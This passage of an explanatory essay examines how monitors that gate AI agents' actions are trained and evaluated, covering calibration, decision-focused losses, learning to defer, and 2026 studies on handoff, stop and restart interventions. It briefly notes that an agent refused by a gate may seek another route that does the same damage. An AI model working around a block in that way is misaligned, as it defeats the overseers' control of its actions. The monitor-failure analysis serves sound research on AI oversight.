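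Even the best of these figures, an average gap of nearly nine percentage points, is larger than the threshold of a gate that cuts at 0.05. Averages like this also don't show how accurate the scores near 0.05 are. The general bound is too loose to help. With an ECE of 0.0875, it limits the loss from trusting the score to 0.175 per action, on a scale where a missed harm counts as a loss of 1. If 1% of actions are harmful, blocking nothing loses only 0.01 per action, so at that rate the bound is useful only if the ECE is below 0.005.

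## The case for training on the cost of decisions

If a monitor's confidence is off by nearly nine percentage points and the gate it feeds has a threshold of 0.05, some decisions will be wrong. The monitor's builder can't prevent that, but can influence which mistakes it makes. Training on decisions aims to limit the errors in confidence to cases where they don't change what the gate does.

Most of the theory comes from operations research, the study of how to choose routes, stock levels, schedules and investments. The usual approach is *predict-then-optimize*. A delivery company trains a model to predict the travel time on each road as accurately as possible, and a solver then finds the fastest route according to those predictions. *Decision-focused learning* keeps both steps but trains the model to minimize the actual travel time of the chosen routes. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in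 *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, grant that perfect predictions would lead to perfect decisions. But every model makes errors on a hard task, and training for accuracy determines which errors it makes without accounting for how they affect the decision.

The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The first always costs 1, and the cost of the second depends on a feature x, such as the weather, that ranges from 0 to 8. The driver only needs to know which route costs less, and the answer changes near x = 1. The model predicts the second route's cost with a straight line, which can't fit the data everywhere. The line with the smallest squared error puts the change at x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. Liu's alternative line fits the data much worse overall, but it puts the change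 in the right place and leads to near-optimal choices.

Liu also concludes that it is more useful to collect observations with x between 0 and 2. Trips with x above 4 improve the fit, but the better route there is already obvious. By the same reasoning, a builder with money for 1,000 labels would spend it on borderline actions, not on commands that are plainly safe or plainly destructive.

*Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) with the same main title, gives an even simpler example. Two items are worth 2.5 and 3, and there is room for only one. Predicting 1.5 and 3 gives the same squared error as predicting 2.5 and 2, which is 1, but only the first prediction leads to the right choice. Predicting 1.5 and 4 doubles the squared error and still leads to the right choice.

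### The SPO loss, and the gate as a linear problem

The standard measure of such mistakes comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. Let w be a decision, S the set of permitted decisions, and c the list of true costs, so that the total cost of a decision is c·w. The model doesn't know c and predicts ĉ. Write w\*(ĉ) for the decision in S that would be cheapest if ĉ were correct. The *SPO loss* is

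c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c),

the true cost of the decision the prediction led to, minus the true cost of the best decision. Nothing in it measures how close ĉ is to c. If several decisions tie under ĉ, Elmachtoub and Grigas count the worst of them. Otherwise a model could predict zero for every cost, which makes every decision look optimal, and get a perfect result.

An allow-or-block gate fits this form. Let w = 1 mean block and w = 0 mean allow, with values in between standing for a gate that blocks at random with probability w. Let y be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. With a as the cost of a false block and b as the cost of a miss, the decision costs

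wa(1 − y) + (1 − w)by = by + w[a(1 − y) − by].

The term b·y is the same whatever the gate does, so the gate only has to minimize c·w over w in [0, 1], where c = a(1 − y) − b·y is the net cost of blocking. This cost is a for a harmless action and −b for a harmful one, or 1 and −19 with the usual costs. A monitor that reports a risk score s is in effect predicting that the cost is ĉ = a − (a + b)s, which here is 1 − 20s. The gate blocks when ĉ is negative, which happens when s is above 0.05.

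If the gate blocks a harmless action, the SPO loss is a − 0 = a. If it allows a harmful one, the loss is 0 − (−b) = b. A correct decision has zero loss. The SPO loss of a gate is therefore its cost-weighted error, which was 412 for the calibrated two-score monitor. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove the equal-cost case, where the SPO loss is the number of errors.

### A loss with no slope

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. This doesn't work with the SPO loss, because a small change in the prediction usually leaves the loss unchanged. If the monitor predicts ĉ = 0.4 for a harmful action, the gate allows it and the loss is 19. The loss is still 19 at ĉ = 0.39, and it stays there until ĉ crosses zero, where it drops to 0. The slope is zero on both sides of the drop and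 undefined at it. Averaging the loss over a training set adds more drops, but the slope between them is still zero.

Routes and schedules have the same difficulty. Mandi and colleagues explain that the best solution to a linear problem always lies at one of the finitely many corners of the permitted set. A small change in the predicted costs therefore nearly always leaves the solution at the same corner. The loss also isn't *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so a method that only moves downhill can get stuck. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that minimizing it exactly is at least as hard as minimizing the number of classification errors, which can be computationally intractable. A program can search for the best values when a model has two or three adjustable numbers, but a language model has too many.

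Researchers have found several ways around this. One is to train on a *surrogate*, a different loss that has a useful slope and, ideally, the same minimum. Elmachtoub and Grigas built theirs, SPO+, by replacing the SPO loss with successively larger quantities that are easier to handle. They first rewrite it, exactly, as a minimum over a multiplier applied to the predicted costs. They then fix the multiplier at 2, and finally swap the best decision under the predicted costs for the best decision under the true ones. The result is

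max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w, plus 2ĉ·w\*(c) − c·w\*(c).

SPO+ is convex in ĉ and never smaller than the SPO loss, so driving it to zero drives the decision cost to zero too.

### Where SPO+ goes wrong for a gate

For the gate, S is the interval from 0 to 1, and the first term is c − 2ĉ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Write (z)₊ for z when it is positive and 0 when it isn't. A harmless action has c > 0, the best decision is w = 0, and the other two terms vanish, leaving (c − 2ĉ)₊. A harmful action has c < 0 and the best decision is w = 1, so the loss is (c − 2ĉ)₊ + 2ĉ − c, which simplifies to (2ĉ − c)₊. With c equal to a or −b, the expected loss for an action with risk p is

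(1 − p)(a − 2ĉ)₊ + p(2ĉ + b)₊.

Between ĉ = −b/2 and ĉ = a/2, the slope of the expected loss is −2(1 − p) + 2p, or 4p − 2, which doesn't depend on the costs a and b. If p is below 0.5, the expected loss is lowest at ĉ = a/2, and the gate allows the action. If p is above 0.5, it is lowest at ĉ = −b/2, and the gate blocks the action. The gate therefore switches from allowing to blocking at p = 0.5 instead of a/(a + b), however bad a miss is.

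During training, each harmless example raises the prediction as much as each harmful example lowers it, so the more common kind determines the outcome. In the earlier set of 1,000 actions, 70 of the 100 riskiest were harmless. A monitor that learned perfectly from SPO+ would therefore allow all 100, and the total cost would be 912, the same as with no monitor.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that justifies SPO+. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the SPO loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Travel times with bell-shaped errors meet that condition. The gate's costs don't, because they take only two values, 1 and −19, and are symmetric about their mean only when p is exactly 0.5. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2020), in *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes*, show that when there is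 a single cost to predict, the best prediction under SPO+ has the sign of the median cost, while the best decision depends on the mean. For an action with a 30% risk, the median cost of blocking is 1 and the mean is −5. They also show that, in classification among several categories, SPO+ can't identify the most likely category if none has a probability of at least one half.

The repair, a weighted hinge loss, is older than SPO+. The *hinge loss*, which support vector machines use, is zero when a prediction is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1 and rises in a straight line otherwise. With equal costs, SPO+ for the gate is a rescaled hinge loss. Unequal costs can be handled by weighting the two kinds of example, using a(1 − ĉ)₊ for a harmless action and b(1 + ĉ)₊ for a harmful one. For ĉ between −1 and 1, the expected loss then has slope pb − (1 − p)a, which changes sign at p =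 a/(a + b), where the gate should switch.

Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, proves that this kind of weighting works for any surrogate that is sound when errors cost the same. "Calibrated" in the title means that minimizing the surrogate leads to the right decision, and has nothing to do with probabilities. Scott also gives a test for convex losses that a builder can do by hand. If u and v are the steepness of the loss at a prediction of zero for a harmless and a harmful example, respectively, the decision switches at u/(u + v). For SPO+, both are 2, which gives 0.5. For the weighted hinge loss, they are a and b, which gives a/(a + b).

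So for a gate that only allows or blocks actions, decision-focused learning amounts to reweighting examples, which Elkan analyzed in 2001, but with a different loss. Unlike with weighted log loss, a monitor trained ideally on the hinge loss predicts −1 for every action it would block, even when the decision is close.

### Smoothing the decision, or learning the loss

Another family of remedies keeps the decision cost unchanged but lets the decision vary continuously during training. Wilder and colleagues add a small penalty, γ times the squared size of w, to the solver's objective. For the gate, the solver now minimizes ĉw + γw², which gives w = −ĉ/(2γ), limited to between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the gate blocks fully when ĉ is below −1, allows fully when ĉ is above 0, and "half blocks" at −0.5. The cost cw then changes gradually as ĉ moves between −1 and 0, so gradient descent has a slope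 to follow. Wilder and colleagues remove the penalty after training, and the gate again either blocks or allows.

Smoothing avoids the error in SPO+. The expected cost is w times the mean of c, so it is lowest at full blocking when the mean is negative and at no blocking when the mean is positive. The decision therefore switches at a/(a + b). However, the smoothed loss isn't convex, and it is still flat outside the band, so a harmful action with ĉ = 0.4 gives no training signal in this example. A second way to smooth is to add random noise to the prediction, solve the problem many times and average the decisions. With bell-shaped noise, the gate's average decision follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat far from zero but never completely flat.

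Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, argue that designing a surrogate for each new problem takes too much skill and effort, so they have a program learn one. For each training case, the program generates many predictions near the true values and uses the solver to compute the decision cost of each. It then fits a simple convex function to these costs, such as a squared error with separate weights for predicting too high and too low. The network trains on the fitted functions without needing the solver again. The method did better than training for accuracy in all three resource-allocation tasks, and better than hand-designed surrogates in two.

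Separate weights for overestimates and underestimates suit a gate, since overestimating the value of allowing a harmless action never leads to a false block. But Shah and colleagues assume that the network's predictions will be close to the true values, and for a gate they often aren't. The true value is 1 for a harmless action and −19 for a harmful one, while a sensible prediction for an action with a 4% risk of harm is 0.2. If such an action turns out to be harmful, and the program has only tried predictions between −24 and −14, every prediction it tried will have led to a correct block, so the fitted loss won't penalize allowing the action. A builder would have to sample predictions much more widely.

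Liu lists several newer surrogates, and the software library PyEPO includes many of the common ones. Most of them are meant for problems where the best decision is hard to compute. For a single action, the sign of ĉ determines the best decision, so the weighted hinge loss or weighted log loss is usually enough for a simple gate.

### Three actions and a straight line

A small calculation shows what training on decisions can gain. Suppose a monitor receives one feature of each action, x, such as the number of remote machines a command touches. The values 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, and their true risks are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60. With costs of 1 and 19, the gate should allow the first two kinds of action and block the third. Suppose also that the monitor's score must be a linear function of x.

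| x | True risk | Least-squares line | The line −0.4 + 0.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.085 (allow) | −0.4 (allow) |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.21 (block) | −0.1 (allow) |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.505 (block) | 0.2 (block) |
| Brier score | | 0.108 | 0.204 |
| Cost per action | | 0.523 | 0.323 |

The least-squares line has to pass far above 0.02 at x = 1 to get anywhere near 0.60 at x = 2, so the gate blocks the middle group needlessly. The other line estimates risk badly, with two of its three values negative and a Brier score nearly twice as high. Yet it makes every decision correctly, and its cost of 0.323 is the lowest any gate could achieve with this feature. Many other lines would do as well, since the score only has to cross 0.05 somewhere between x = 1 and x = 2. Training on the cost-weighted hinge loss produces one of them, ĉ = 3 − 2x, which is negative only for the third group.

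Defenders of calibrated probabilities would keep the least-squares line and raise the threshold from 0.05 to 0.3. The gate then allows the scores of −0.085 and 0.21 and blocks 0.505, at a cost of 0.323 per action. Any threshold between 0.21 and 0.505 works, and a builder can find one by trying several on labelled cases. Recalibration is better still because it maps the three scores to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60, which work at any operator's threshold. Either fix works because the scores, like the inflated monitor's, were already in the right order.

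Few people would fit probabilities with a straight line. Logistic regression, the standard simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, passes the line's output through an S-shaped curve to keep it between 0 and 1. Trained on log loss with ample data from these three groups, it gives probabilities of about 0.001, 0.038 and 0.591. All three are on the correct side of 0.05, even though the training used no information about how harmful a miss is.

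This side also has a more general theorem. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan prove that ordinary squared error leads to the best decisions for every distribution of costs with finite variance, symmetric or not, even though it contains no information about the decision problem. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge the same property of least squares and say that theory alone can't show SPO+ to be better. For the gate, the theorem limits the extra cost per action to (a + b) times the root-mean-square error of the risk score. With costs of 1 and 19, a root-mean-square error of one percentage point can add at most 0.2 per action. That limit is loose, since allowing everything costs only 0.19 per action when 1% of actions are harmful, but it shrinks to zero as the scores improve.

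The theorem guarantees good decisions only if the scores approach the true risks. A misspecified model's scores can't do so, however much data it has. According to Liu, this is the situation in which decision-focused learning has an advantage (with a well-specified model, it may learn more slowly).

### When the order is wrong too

Moving a threshold can't help if the monitor ranks actions in the wrong order. Suppose an agent deletes files and sends web requests, both inside and outside the company's network. Deleting files is more dangerous inside the network, but sending a web request is more dangerous outside it. The four kinds of action are equally common. The monitor is a logistic regression with one weight for the type of action and one for the location, trained on log loss with unlimited data.

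| Action | True risk | Logistic regression's score | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files, outside | 0.50 | 0.572 | Block |
| Delete files, inside | 0.90 | 0.828 | Block |
| Web request, outside | 0.10 | 0.028 | Block |
| Web request, inside | 0.02 | 0.092 | Allow |

The model has only one weight for location, and most of the evidence for it comes from file deletion, where the difference in risk is large. As a result, the model also assigns higher risk to web requests with inside targets. At a threshold of 0.05, the gate gets both kinds of web request wrong, at a cost of 0.87 per action. Moving the threshold can reduce the cost to 0.62 at best, by blocking everything, and the usual recalibration methods can do no better.

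A monitor with the same two features and the same additive form can do better if it is trained on the cost-weighted hinge loss. It treats an inside target as safer. This is wrong for file deletion but harmless, because the gate blocks all deletions anyway. The monitor makes all four decisions correctly, at 0.47 per action. A supporter of calibration would say that the builder should have let the effect of location depend on the type of action, since logistic regression would be exactly right with that one extra weight. The disagreement is then about how often a real monitor lacks something like that weight.

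Wilder and colleagues found this kind of difference in trained networks. They trained small networks of one or two layers for accuracy, then trained the same designs separately, with smoothing, on the value of the resulting decisions. They also trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, for accuracy. The first task was to choose 10 of 100 advertising channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible. The second was to pair up scientific papers by predicting which ones cite each other. The third was to choose 10 films that together featured as many popular actors as possible, using only users' ratings of the films. The table gives the better result of the two network sizes for each kind of training, averaged over 30 random splits of the data.

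| Task | Networks trained on decisions | Networks trained for accuracy | Random forest | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers reached | 72.6 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 18.9 |
| Correct pairs | 6.15 | 3.49 | 3.66 | 2.45 |
| Actors covered | 29.8 | 22.8 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

The networks that made better decisions were mostly worse predictors by the usual measures. In the advertising task, the best decision-trained network had a mean squared error about 17 times that of the same network trained for accuracy. In the film task, the most successful network scored lower than the best accuracy-trained network even on AUROC, which measures ranking (0.593 against 0.674).

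Wilder and colleagues then compared the one-layer advertising networks' predictions of each channel's total reach. Most channels had a true value below 1, and the decision-trained network predicted at least 13 for all of them. But its predictions tracked the true values closely, with a squared correlation of 0.94, so it could pick out the few channels worth buying. The accuracy-trained network's predictions were closer to the true values for ordinary channels, but it was worse at finding the exceptional ones. An engineer could correct the decision-trained network's inflated numbers afterwards, but an adjustment that keeps the channels in the same order could not fix the accuracy-trained network's ranking.

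However, a random forest trained only for accuracy tied with the best decision-trained network in the advertising task, where it also had the lowest error of all the models. Wilder and colleagues attribute this to the task's synthetic data, whose features were informative enough to allow near-perfect predictions. In the other two tasks, which used real data with much weaker features, the forest did far worse than the best decision-trained network. This fits the theory that the choice of training loss matters only when a model can't get close to the truth.

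These tasks differ from a simple gate because the choices compete with each other. Choices can also compete in a gate that hands actions to people. If a reviewer has time for ten actions a day, the system has to pick the ten most worth checking, and Mandi and colleagues list choosing the best k items among the problems that fit the linear form. The threshold is no longer fixed at a/(a + b), because whether an action makes the list depends on what else the agents did that day. Overestimating the risk of an action already near the top doesn't change which actions get reviewed. Training a monitor to fill the list well would mainly improve its ability to distinguish the tenth most dangerous action from the eleventh, whether their risks are near 60% or near 1%.

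## Whether predicted risk is the right quantity to estimate

A human reviewer should sometimes see a less risky action before a riskier one. The riskier action may belong to a task that can no longer be fixed, where review would change nothing, while one sentence from the reviewer might fix the less risky one. Both sides of the argument so far assume that the monitor should estimate how likely an action is to do harm, and they disagree about how to train it. Several studies from 2026 challenge that assumption. Most of them concern monitors that predict whether an agent will fail at its task, paired with gates that can let the agent continue, hand its task to a stronger model, restart it or stop it.

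### Two states with the same risk

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) describes two points in an agent's work that have the same failure risk, although handing the task to a stronger model can rescue it at only one of them. In the paper's payoffs, a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and stopping early 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. Suppose the agent would fail 80% of the time at both points if it continued. A stronger model would succeed 90% of the time at point A but only 10% of the time at point B, where the agent has already ruined something the task needs.

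| | Continue | Hand off | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | −0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | Hand off |
| Case B | −0.60 | −0.85 | 0 | Stop |

The *intervention value* is the expected utility of intervening at a given point. The *advantage* of intervening is that value minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue. The advantage is 1.35 in case A and −0.25 in case B.

If the two cases are equally common, a gate that receives only the 80% risk has to treat them alike. Its best option is to stop both, which gives 0, because handing off both gives −0.05 on average. A gate that could distinguish them would average 0.375. Zhang and colleagues call this difference the *abstraction loss*. It is the expected utility of taking the best action at every point, minus that of the best rule that uses only the score. The loss is zero exactly when the score is *sufficient* for control, meaning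 that some rule based on the score alone always picks a best action. The score in this example is perfectly calibrated, and collecting more data wouldn't reduce the loss.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive a formula for this loss when there are two actions. Among cases with the same score, the loss is half the difference between the average absolute advantage of one action over the other and the absolute value of the average advantage. Continuing is never best in the example, so the choice is between handing off and stopping. Handing off is better by 0.75 in case A and worse by 0.85 in case B. The average absolute advantage is therefore 0.80, the absolute value of the average is 0.05, and half the difference is again 0.375. The loss is zero when all cases with the same score favor the same action, even if the score omits other information about them.

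Predicted risk is enough for a gate that can only allow or block an action. The advantage of blocking is (a + b)p − a, which rises linearly with p and changes sign at the usual threshold, a/(a + b). This works because blocking has a fixed result: it gains b by averting the harm if there was one and loses a if there wasn't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* traces the fixed-payoff case to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer. It concludes that a risk threshold is optimal only when the advantage of intervening moves in one direction as risk rises, though strictly the advantage only needs to change sign once. Handoffs and restarts don't have fixed results. Blocking may not either, because an agent like Claude Code looks for another route after a refusal, and that route may be safer or may do the same damage with a different command.

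Recalibration can't separate case A from case B, because both have the same predicted risk. If it moves the 80% risk to 65%, both cases move to 65%. Suppose a strictly increasing map T turns raw scores into calibrated ones. T preserves the order of the scores, so an operator who used to hand off everything above 0.7 can get the same decisions by handing off everything above T(0.7). The same is true of any other threshold, or of several thresholds used together, so recalibration changes neither the set of available policies nor the best policy in it.

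Recalibrating the inflated monitor reduced its loss in the earlier example only because the threshold stayed at 0.05. An operator who can already find the best threshold by trial gains nothing from recalibration. Isotonic regression can make matters worse because it maps some different scores to the same value, which removes some of the available policies.

### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers met the same problem in systems that pass hard cases to a human expert. An older approach, which follows Chow, gives a model a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer, so the model declines when it is least certain. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the expert's loss on each case, an approach they called *learning to defer*. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every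 example.

They illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma and is often wrong about tumors without pigment. A rule based on the model's uncertainty sends those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing these tumors, the model should make the diagnosis.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when every error is equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the expert's probability of being right is at least as high as the model's confidence in its best answer. If the model is 60% sure of a diagnosis that the doctor would get right 55% of the time, the model should answer. If it is 90% sure and the doctor would be right 97% of the time, it should defer. A threshold on the model's uncertainty would get at least one of these cases wrong.

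In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to retinal photographs that both doctors and an algorithm had graded for diabetic eye disease. They ranked images by the difference between the estimated human error and the algorithm's error, then gave doctors the images where human effort would help most. The error rate was about 5.5% when doctors graded everything, 4% when the algorithm did, and 3.5% when the two split the work. Part of that last gain came from having several doctors look at each remaining image rather than from better selection. Selecting images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but predicting human and algorithm error separately did better.

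Researchers can ask a doctor to grade every image in a dataset and compare the answers with the truth. But if an agent continued at step 7 of a task and failed, researchers can't tell from its log whether a stronger model taking over at that step would have succeeded.

### Trying every action from the same point

Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes by running every available action from the same point in a task. Most of their experiments use ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. They recorded agents built on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and picked points in each recording. They then replayed the agent to each point, checked that every step matched the original, and ran each action from there. The agent could continue, stop, or hand over to the simulator's built-in expert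 planner, which kept control until it finished the task or ran out of steps. They also subtracted 0.01 per step from the payoffs above.

These branches supply training labels and a way to test policies. A policy's regret is the utility of the best branch minus the utility of the branch the policy chose, averaged over test points. A regret of 0.5 is a quarter of the difference between a success and a failure. In use, the monitor receives 26 features of the work so far, including the step number, the type of the latest action and the agent's stated confidence, and doesn't run any branches.

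The central experiment changed what the monitor learned to predict and kept nearly everything else fixed. For each single target, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of random forest on the same features. They then used validation data to choose two thresholds, which divided the scores into three ranges, and to assign an action to each range. The main test covered 568 points from 26 runs. A second test covered 952 points spread through the agents' work in eight runs.

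| What the monitor predicted | Regret, main test | Regret, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handoff would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the handoff over continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of the handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utilities of continuing and of the handoff | 0.069 | 0.095 |

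Replacing failure labels with the utility of the handoff reduced regret by 0.419 in the main test (95% interval 0.340 to 0.501). Predicting the utility of continuing helped much less, so the gain came from information about the handoff, not just from a finer-grained label.

Predicting the advantage of handing off over continuing worked less well than predicting the handoff's utility, because the gate could also stop. An advantage of 0.5 might mean that the handoff is worth 0.7 and continuing 0.2, in which case the gate should hand off. It might also mean that they are worth −0.2 and −0.7, in which case the gate should stop. Predicting the two utilities separately distinguishes these cases. The monitor that did this had the lowest regret in the main test, although it also used a different rule to choose the action. In the second test, it did no better than the best monitor that predicted a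 single quantity.

Some of the failure monitor's regret came from badly chosen thresholds. The validation sets in the main test had only 4 to 20 points each. When Zhang and colleagues used the test outcomes to choose the thresholds and the order of actions, the failure score's regret fell from 0.506 under their standard rule to 0.275. Test outcomes wouldn't be available in practice, and a single score trained on intervention outcomes still did better without them, at 0.229, but its advantage was much smaller than in the comparison with the standard rule. In the second test, which had 57 to 60 validation points per run, the standard failure rule had a regret of 0.286, higher than the 0.263 from handing off at every point without a monitor.

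The failure score predicted failure fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of about 0.06. But among points with a score above 0.7, handing off was best for 46% and stopping for 48%, and the two kinds were mixed throughout that range.

Zhang and colleagues also recalibrated the agent's stated confidence with Platt scaling. Its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318. These figures pool the data from all runs, so they aren't comparable with the table. Isotonic regression raised the regret of the failure score from 0.358 to 0.462. The unchanged regret under Platt scaling was almost mathematically guaranteed, because the scores stayed in the same order and the researchers chose new thresholds after recalibrating. The Platt result also doesn't test calibrated scores with a threshold calculated from costs.

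### A real handoff

The built-in planner is an unusually reliable expert, so Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. The gate chose after every step whether to continue, hand off or stop. They had trained the monitors on branches that used the same GPT-5.4 handoff, and froze the monitors before the test.

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Stopped | Average utility |
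|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Threshold on failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Trained on intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Stop after the first step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The gate trained on intervention outcomes led to about 135 completed tasks with 105 handoffs, while the failure-risk gate led to 112 completed tasks with 144 handoffs. The intervention-trained gate also had a higher success rate than handing off every time, presumably because the small agent completes some tasks that GPT-5.4 would fail after taking over.

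The result looks less impressive beside the last row, which shows that stopping immediately, which accomplishes nothing, does better than the failure-risk gate on these payoffs and only 0.030 worse than the best policy. Zhang and colleagues give no interval for that difference. They also say they can't tell how much of the online gain came from better handoffs and how much from better stopping, because they didn't hold the number of handoffs fixed. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the training target either, because the two gates also differ in how they turn features into decisions.

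Gains were much smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the controller trained on intervention outcomes reduced regret by 0.076. The reduction was 0.029 on the math problems of GSM8K and 0.019, with an interval that includes zero, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. For GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention was to have the same model answer again with a tool, which often doesn't help.

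To test whether the weak intervention was the reason, Zhang and colleagues replaced it in the data with one that always produced the right answer. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. They point out that an intervention that never fails also makes risk sufficient for choosing the action. With their payoffs for these tasks, the intervention is always worth 0.9 and continuing at risk p is worth 1 − 1.5p, so the gate should intervene whenever p is above 1/15. The remaining gain must come from how well each method estimates and uses the risk.

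A weaker expert can change which quantity works best. When Zhang and colleagues made the ALFWorld planner take random actions up to 40% of the time, every target that involved the handoff still beat the failure label. When they limited the planner to two or three steps before the episode ended, the single targets did worse than the failure label on average. Only the pair of utilities did better, cutting regret from 0.232 to 0.106 with two steps and from 0.347 to 0.214 with three. These groups had only six runs each.

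The training data is also slow to collect. Running both branches took about twice as long as running only the continuation, although in a separate experiment, using only a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the gain. More seriously, branching needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A builder can restore a simulated kitchen or a copy of a code repository, but can't unsend an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

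### Accurate alarms that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an accurate failure monitor interrupts an agent without any estimate of whether the interruption will help. They trained a small language model to predict failure, using 7,636 steps from agents answering questions in HotpotQA and GAIA, a harder set that often requires tools. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on unseen tasks from the same sets. When it predicted failure with a probability above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

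Without the monitor, agents built on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time on HotpotQA. The least harmful form of intervention reduced their success rate by about 26 percentage points on HotpotQA and by 30 points on GAIA, in a test of only 30 tasks. Under the best setting, the same monitor had almost no effect on GLM-4.7 in HotpotQA.

The explanation starts with two rates. The recovery rate, r, is the share of tasks that would have failed but succeed with the intervention. The disruption rate, d, is the share that would have succeeded but now fail. If the agent fails a fraction p of its tasks on its own, the intervention changes the success rate by

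pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d).

In one run of 100 HotpotQA tasks, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B succeeded at 58 on its own. Intervention turned 7 of the 42 failures into successes and 11 of the 58 successes into failures, so r was 17% and d was 19%. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time. This agent failed 42% of the time, so it completed four fewer tasks with the monitor than without it.

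ALFWorld was different because the agent rarely succeeded. In a pilot on 50 tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding a warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying an intervention.

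The formula is necessarily correct for the tasks used to measure r and d, because it only counts gains and losses. When someone applies it to new tasks, it becomes a prediction whose accuracy depends on the estimates of r and d. At a success rate of 11%, a run of 50 tasks gives only about five successes for estimating the disruption rate. If a few outcomes had been different, the break-even point could have been above the failure rate of 89%.

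Vasudev and colleagues report that every loss they analyzed came from interrupting an agent in its first two steps when it would otherwise have succeeded. In one example, an agent asked which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2* had the right answer immediately. The monitor interrupted it, the agent started searching, the search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotpotQA, the share of tasks that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

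Changing the threshold didn't solve this. For the Qwen agent, thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 all lowered success compared with not intervening, and 0.7 did the least harm. Even perfect prediction would have had limited value. Intervening only in tasks that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added about 7 to 11.

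Vasudev and colleagues also compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the monitor. They used temperature scaling and left the threshold at 0.6, so calibration in effect raised the threshold on the raw score. At Qwen's fitted temperature of 2.27, a raw score had to exceed about 0.72 to trigger an intervention. At GLM's temperature of 8.81, it had to exceed about 0.97, and interventions on HotpotQA fell from 2.5 to 0.73 per task.

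Fewer interruptions are useful when interruptions do harm, but on ALFWorld interruptions helped. The paper attributes the calibrated monitor's weaker results there to temperatures fitted on question answering, which suppressed useful interventions. This explanation is uncertain because, according to another passage in the paper, the temperatures came from ALFWorld data. The differences are also small. Qwen's success rate went from 8.6% before calibration to 7.8% after it with the warning, and from 7.9% to 6.9% with the undo, well below the four-point difference the test could reliably detect.

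Jain and Vedam use a calculation to separate the quality of an alarm from the quality of the response. Suppose 100 attempts are under way and half will fail. An alarm with 90% accuracy restarts 45 of the failures and 5 of the successes. If restarts never work, the alarm loses 5 successes. If they work 10% of the time, it breaks even. If they work 80% of the time, the 50 restarts produce 40 successes instead of 5, a gain of 35.

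Their experiments with coding agents found little benefit from restarting at a fixed point. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting after 16 model calls appeared to raise the success rate by 2.29 points, but a later analysis traced the gain to a single failed attempt. The same rule lowered the success rate of an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash by 42 points, because many of its successes came after the sixteenth call. The restarts followed a fixed number of calls rather than a trained monitor's predictions, so the results are evidence about the value of restarting but provide little evidence about failure prediction.

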